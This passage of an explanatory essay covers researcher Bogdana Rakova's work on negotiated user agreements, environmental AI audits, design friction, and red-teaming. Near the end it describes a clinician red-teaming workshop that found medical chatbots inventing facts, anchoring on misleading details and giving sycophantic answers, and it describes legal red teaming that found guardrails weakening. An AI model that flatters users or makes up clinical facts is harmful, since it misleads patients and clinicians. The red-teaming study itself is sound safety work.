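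By November 2025 the app had 13,000 users, and it had received about 10,000 requests for help in September, according to team figures in the BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy*. Its help button records 20 seconds of audio and alerts a private response centre, whose operator calls the user. An encrypted "vault" stores evidence. The chatbot, Zuzi, was due to launch in November. Tima's team had asked more than 800 people why they did not seek help and how they discussed violence by phone or online. People told the team that they wanted the chatbot to resemble an aunt they could confide in.

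Lisa Vetten, a South African specialist in gender-based violence, told the BBC that she worries when chatbots "give women very confident answers to their legal problems". She said they can offer useful information but can't handle complex difficulties or replace human counselling. Her caution applies to two of the roles Kwanele had planned, legal analyst and therapist. The workshop's proposal to connect users with social workers addresses part of her concern, provided that a social worker is available when someone asks.

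GRIT's growth doesn't show whether Terms-we-Serve-with works. The September requests came before Zuzi's planned launch, and pressing a panic button doesn't show what a woman thinks of the user agreement. The 800 conversations are closer to the spirit of co-constitution than the expert workshop was, but a team that cared about its users might well have held them without any framework. A real test would be whether users had changed a term, or whether their complaints had led GRIT to change the chatbot.

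### Would users negotiate, and would companies listen?

One doubt is that people who don't read contracts are unlikely to negotiate them. Rakova cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person agrees to in a year would take nearly 76 working days. She and her co-authors take some encouragement from a 2012 experiment by the legal scholar Zev Eigen, in which people who could change even one term engaged with the contract before consenting. *TermSight* (2025), a study of an AI tool that helps people read terms of service, also found that participants became more willing to spend time on them. But people in a study have set aside time for the task, unlike someone trying to book a ride.

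Rakova concedes that negotiation would slow users down, but she thinks it could also build trust. She suggests games or quizzes to make the terms easier to understand. Collective drafting seems a better answer, because a few paid representatives can study a contract on behalf of thousands. A tailored agreement can also cover details that a law for the general public can't. But choosing the representatives is difficult because, as the authors note, people within one community have very different experiences.

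Another doubt is whether participation gives people any power. A company might consult a community, advertise the fact and carry on as before. Rakova and colleagues warn of this, citing work by Abeba Birhane and others on "participation-washing". They add that the usual forums may be inaccessible, and that taking part can be risky for some people, such as undocumented migrants. They propose paying participants, putting the needs of marginalised groups first and writing the right to refuse into the agreement. These measures would make consultation fairer, but the company would still decide whether to begin it and whom to invite.

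Kwanele is the only organisation that the 2023 paper names as having used the framework. Mozilla Foundation says Rakova promoted it among start-ups she mentored but doesn't name them, so others may have used parts of it. Kwanele was also an unusually easy case, because it already existed to help the people who would use its product. A large company that benefits from one-sided terms has much less reason to give them up. Ma and Luo (2024), in *Terms of Use in the Age of AI*, note that many existing agreements use ambiguous language about harm and risk to avoid future liability. Their own project, which Ma began after her work with Rakova, is more modest. They plan to prototype interfaces that help consumers understand the risks and their choices.

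AI builders often asked Rakova how to get a company to change. Her Mozilla Foundation post points them to what individuals and communities can do, which is a weak answer if the company isn't interested. The 2023 paper gives a better answer and calls on policymakers to require third-party oversight and support negotiated agreements through regulation. Most of the practitioners she interviewed in 2019 said their companies acted only under outside pressure, which a legal requirement would supply.

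## Examining AI systems through environmental audits, friction and red teaming

Rakova and her co-authors want policymakers to require third-party oversight of AI, but overseers first need a way to find out what a system does to people. Since 2023, Rakova has worked on several ways to do this. With Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, she widened the algorithmic audit to include environmental harm. Through her Speculative Friction Initiative, she looks for moments when users should stop and think about what an AI system is doing. She has also red teamed chatbots with clinicians.

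### An audit that includes land and water

Rakova's environmental work began while she was at Accenture. *Leveraging traditional ecological knowledge in ecosystem restoration projects utilizing machine learning* (Rakova and Winter, 2020) examines software that helps people restore forests. Such software uses satellite and drone images for tasks such as detecting logging or estimating how much carbon a forest could store. But an image can't show that a grove matters to a community's ceremonies, or that local people have tended it for generations.

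Rakova and Winter therefore wanted developers to work with people who hold traditional ecological knowledge, meaning the knowledge, practices and beliefs about an environment that a community passes down. One of their examples is the forest gardens of the Chagga people in the foothills of Mount Kilimanjaro, where a single garden can contain more than 500 species. They also warned against romanticising indigenous peoples. They wanted communities involved early because developers usually improve a model through repeated trial and error, but a mistake in an ecosystem may be irreversible.

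Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, extended this concern to algorithmic audits in general. The term "social-ecological-technological systems" comes from sustainability research, where it describes people, nature and technology that constantly affect one another. In a heatwave, for example, people use more energy to cool their buildings, and the cooling makes the city hotter. Testing one air conditioner in a laboratory would not reveal this effect. Rakova and Dobbe argue that algorithms also do much of their harm through such connections, which they call couplings, so an auditor who examines only the code and data will miss that harm.

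Rakova and Dobbe do not work through a case study, but they discuss large language models several times. The data centres behind these models use energy and can pollute water. People's habits and values change as they use the models, and the models may also affect how communities share knowledge and make decisions about nature. Rakova and Dobbe object to measuring these effects by carbon footprint alone.

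Most auditors look elsewhere. Rakova and Dobbe cite a survey of 189 people in or close to algorithmic auditing, which found that they rely mainly on numerical tools, such as measures of whether a system treats groups equally. To decide what else an auditor should ask, the two authors turned to environmental justice, a movement and field of study concerned with who bears environmental risks, whose experience counts and who takes part in decisions. They arranged their questions in a grid, which this table simplifies:

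| Theme | People and nature | Nature and technology | People and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life and materials | Does the system change anyone's access to water, food or energy? | What damage do its mines, data centres and electronic waste cause? | Who can investigate or regulate the system and its computers? |
| Community and place | Does it disturb a community's knowledge of its land or attachment to it? | Which places bear the environmental costs, and who can see the data? | Whose knowledge counts as data, and how much power do affected people have over the audit? |
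| Humans and other life | Could ecologists, environmental lawyers or local groups review the project? | What are the risks to forests, habitats and biodiversity? | Could the system be biased in ways that affect other species? |

Suppose a city buys a chatbot that runs in a data centre in a dry valley 300 miles away. An ordinary audit might check whether its answers are equally accurate in English and Spanish. But the chatbot could treat all its users fairly and still harm people who have never used it, so an auditor asking Rakova and Dobbe's questions would also go to the valley, find out how much water the cooling takes, and ask whether farmers there had any say.

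Rakova and Dobbe also make three policy recommendations. First, audits should include more perspectives and "open up" their results by showing uncertainties and alternatives instead of a single verdict. A precedent is deliberative mapping, which brought specialists and citizens together to compare options for Britain's radioactive waste. Second, people should have ways to report harm and obtain redress, with whistleblower protection for technology workers. Third, communities should develop their own audits where companies deploy the technology. Rakova and Dobbe point to a Māori data licence that requires any benefits from the data to return to its source.

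The grid would lead an auditor to check places she would probably have ignored, but it doesn't define what counts as a failure. A bias audit can set a maximum gap in error rates, but it's much harder to set a limit on harm to a community's attachment to its land. Responsibility is also difficult to divide, because one data centre may run thousands of systems and the chatbot's share of the water use may be tiny. Rakova and Dobbe call the questions a starting point and leave their use in particular industries to future work.

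### Slowing the user down

Rakova was interested in slowing AI down before the initiative began. In *Slowing Down AI with Speculative Friction*, an essay from her time at Mozilla, she argues that meaningful human oversight depends partly on how quickly AI enters people's lives. She wants people to have time to question a system and imagine alternatives, and she excludes friction that wastes time or harms vulnerable people. One of her examples is a prompt Twitter introduced in 2020 to encourage users to read an article before retweeting it.

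The essay also describes a workshop that Rakova and the designer Jana Thompson ran at Mozilla's 2022 festival. Participants discussed AI projects meant to solve environmental problems, such as the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, and imagined a future in which AI development had slowed down. When Rakova writes about slowing AI, she is mostly writing about how companies design products and bring them into people's lives. She doesn't propose a law, a limit on computing power or a pause in research, and she doesn't appear to have published anything on catastrophic risk from AI.

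She made the case for the initiative in the Mozilla Foundation's *Speculative Friction in Generative AI*. She argues that a smooth product can hide choices from its users. If a feed scrolls endlessly, or a screen steers users towards the option that suits the company (a "dark pattern"), they may never stop to make a decision. A small obstacle can give them a moment to do so. She compares such obstacles to speed bumps, which communities want on some streets but not on every road.

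The post gives several examples, most of which she collected from other people's work:

- a time delay on social media
- a question that tests whether a user understands an important consequence of what she is about to do
- a screen that asks people to choose a web browser, which Mozilla's research found can improve competition (Mozilla makes Firefox, so it has an interest in that finding)

Rakova wanted these to be part of a larger library. On the sign-up form, *Speculative F(r)iction in Generative AI*, she describes it as a "living archive" of design fictions, which are objects or documents from an imagined future that people can discuss as if they were real. For example, doctors could argue over a consent form for a voice assistant in a doctor's surgery before anyone built the assistant, when the design would still be easy to change.

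The project now includes a blog, which the workshop reading list *Suggested Readings* describes as a collection of interviews, fiction, essays, artworks and prototypes. In one interview, *Collective Bargaining Through Code*, the historian and fiction writer Christopher Muscato discusses his story about self-driving vehicles that only the manufacturer can repair. When the interviewer asks him to design one friction intervention that someone could test tomorrow, he suggests a community system that helps travelling groups share resources and information. The idea is attractive, but it wouldn't slow anyone down. If friction can mean any resistance to corporate control of AI, it is very hard to test whether friction works.

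Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, uses the word "friction" more precisely in another interview, *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*. He thinks a delay is worthwhile only if it serves a purpose, such as giving people time to consider the consequences of an action. He gives the example of a doctor who automatically accepts the notes an AI tool took during an appointment. Her expertise contributes nothing and may fade, so the tool might need to make her review them. With Susan Benesch of Harvard, he has explored whether governments could require such delays online without regulating what people say, much as they regulate the time and place of a demonstration. He thinks the hard part is working out when friction helps and what form it should take.

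### Does friction improve judgement?

There is a good case for seamless products. A pause slows down every user, including those who had already thought carefully. People may click through a warning they have seen 50 times, or move to a competitor that doesn't show it. The South African app that grew out of Kwanele has a help button for people in danger, and requiring them to answer a comprehension question before the alarm goes off would be indefensible. Rakova and Frischmann could accept all of this, since neither wants friction everywhere, but anyone deciding where to add friction needs evidence that it works there.

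*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations with AI, found unplanned friction, meaning events that slowed or impeded the user, in 49.7 per cent of them. Friction that led to clarification or learning was concentrated in high-stakes, non-routine tasks. This fits the idea of placing speed bumps selectively. However, the study used a language model to identify productive friction, and unplanned friction may work differently from friction that a designer adds.

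In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 participants do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six that were deliberately harder to use. One required a prompt of at least 20 words and kept its reply to about half the prompt's length. Another answered only with questions. A third blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once. All six made the work slower and more demanding. They also made participants feel that the writing was more their own, though that feeling doesn't mean they noticed its mistakes. The effects on memory were less consistent. Friction helped when the extra effort went into the writing itself, but got in the way when it went into managing the interface.

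*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) measured that more directly in a larger experiment. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft, and put an error into three of the plans. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

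People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but they did significantly better only than the "what if" group, which accepted it most often. Their advantage over people who faced no friction was not statistically significant. Ghosh and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that examining assumptions works better than asking "what if" questions, but weaker evidence that it works better than no friction. Participants also rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so designers who rely on user feedback may choose the less effective kind of question.

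Earlier results are mixed too. According to the literature review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation has reduced blind acceptance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. Yet three interventions of this type failed to reduce bias when 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The review found no test of the method against dark patterns in longer AI conversations, although dark patterns are one of Rakova's main reasons for wanting friction. The experiments give her some support on carefully chosen questions in particular tasks, but they don't support a general belief that slower users judge better.

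### Red teaming with doctors

In August 2024 Rakova took part in a workshop before a conference on machine learning for healthcare. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) lists her among more than two dozen authors. She was not a lead author, and the paper doesn't identify which findings were hers.

The workshop had 46 participants, 18 of them with a clinical background. They worked in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert, and had about two hours to test models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral. The organisers asked them to act as well-meaning clinicians who wanted to help a patient, because most medical users will fit that description, whereas red teamers often act as attackers. A clinician in each group described their normal work, the group thought of tasks a chatbot might do, and they reported any answer that could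 cause harm. They then made small changes to the request to see whether the problem went away.

The groups found 32 requests that produced harmful or potentially harmful answers. The organisers sorted the failures into categories afterwards. The most common were:

- misread images, including a description of how a spine had improved between two X-rays that were in fact the same picture
- invented facts, such as a missing test score that the model made up and then used in its reasoning
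- anchoring, in which a model fixed on a misleading detail in the request
- wrong medical knowledge
- sycophancy, in which a model gave the answer the user seemed to want

Two to four months later, the organisers retried all the requests. When they repeated a request on the model that had originally failed, the same failure appeared in 27 of 37 attempts. Many of the faults that participants had found in GPT-4o also appeared in the other models, but GPT-4o shared relatively few of theirs. Balazadeh and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of test questions can't capture a model's weaknesses for long, and recommend continuous testing.

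Participants recorded only the failures, so nobody can calculate how often the models went wrong. They also preferred to test ChatGPT, and many medical specialties were not represented. All the models are now old, so the categories of failure are probably more useful than the individual results. A hospital can still check a new system for anchoring or sycophancy. The workshop also shows why domain experts matter in red teaming. A software engineer may not notice that a fluent recommendation for surgery doesn't fit the patient's symptoms.

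### When the law supplies the test

DLA Piper applies a similar idea with lawyers in place of doctors. It introduced legal red teaming in a 2024 white paper, shortly after Rakova joined the firm. Lawyers question a client's AI system and look for answers that might break the law, including rules on consumer protection, children's privacy, copyright and the practice of medicine. For example, if a pharmacy's shopping assistant tells a customer exactly how much of a medicine to take for her symptoms, the company could still be in trouble even if the dose is right, if the law treats the answer as medical advice from an unlicensed source.

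DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes tests the firm ran for Fortune 100 and 500 companies on several tools, including a shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and physicians. The firm found potentially unlawful answers in both ordinary use and unusual cases. It also found that small changes to a system could weaken its guardrails, even where the client's data scientists believed they had not touched them. Many clients tested too late, when changes were expensive. Others reacted to a risk with controls so strict that the chatbot could give little more than stock answers, which is another case of friction in the wrong place.

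These findings are plausible, and the one about guardrails matches the instability found in the healthcare workshop. But the firm sells the service, and it gives no client names, failure rates or test records that would let outsiders check its claims. It acknowledges that red teaming can reduce risk but can't eliminate it. It also found that lawyers were better than its automated methods at exposing subtle legal problems. Because lawyers can try only so many questions, the firm was developing AI agents to generate more questions under a lawyer's direction.

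The 2025 white paper doesn't mention Rakova, so its results can't automatically be credited to her. Data & Society describes legal red teaming as central to her job, and an international patent application from 2025 lists her as one of the inventors. The application is better evidence of a technical contribution than a job title, but it is only a request for protection, which national or regional patent offices can refuse, and its list of inventors doesn't show what each person contributed.

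The firm advertises the service in *Your AI Legal Red Teaming Resource Center* as "privileged" testing. Legal privilege lets a client keep certain confidential communications with its lawyers secret, even from a court. The rules differ between countries, but privilege generally covers the communications and not the underlying facts. A company therefore can't keep a chatbot's faults secret just by telling its lawyer about them, though the lawyers' report on those faults may well stay secret.

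This secrecy has a benefit. A company that expects its test results to appear in a lawsuit may decide not to test, and users are better off if it looks for faults and repairs them in private. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it did. Another hospital that buys a similar chatbot can't learn from the first one's mistakes, whereas anyone can read the failures that the healthcare workshop found. Privileged testing conflicts with Rakova and Dobbe's request that auditors open up their results, and with the wish of several practitioners Rakova interviewed in 2019 that companies share their failures as airlines do.

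Whether to disclose the test results is largely the client's decision, since privilege usually belongs to the client, not the lawyers. A company could publish a summary of what the tests found and what it changed, but it would have to consider whether this would waive privilege over the rest. If it discloses nothing, the company may hold the evidence that an injured user needs, as under Rakova's sample liability clause.
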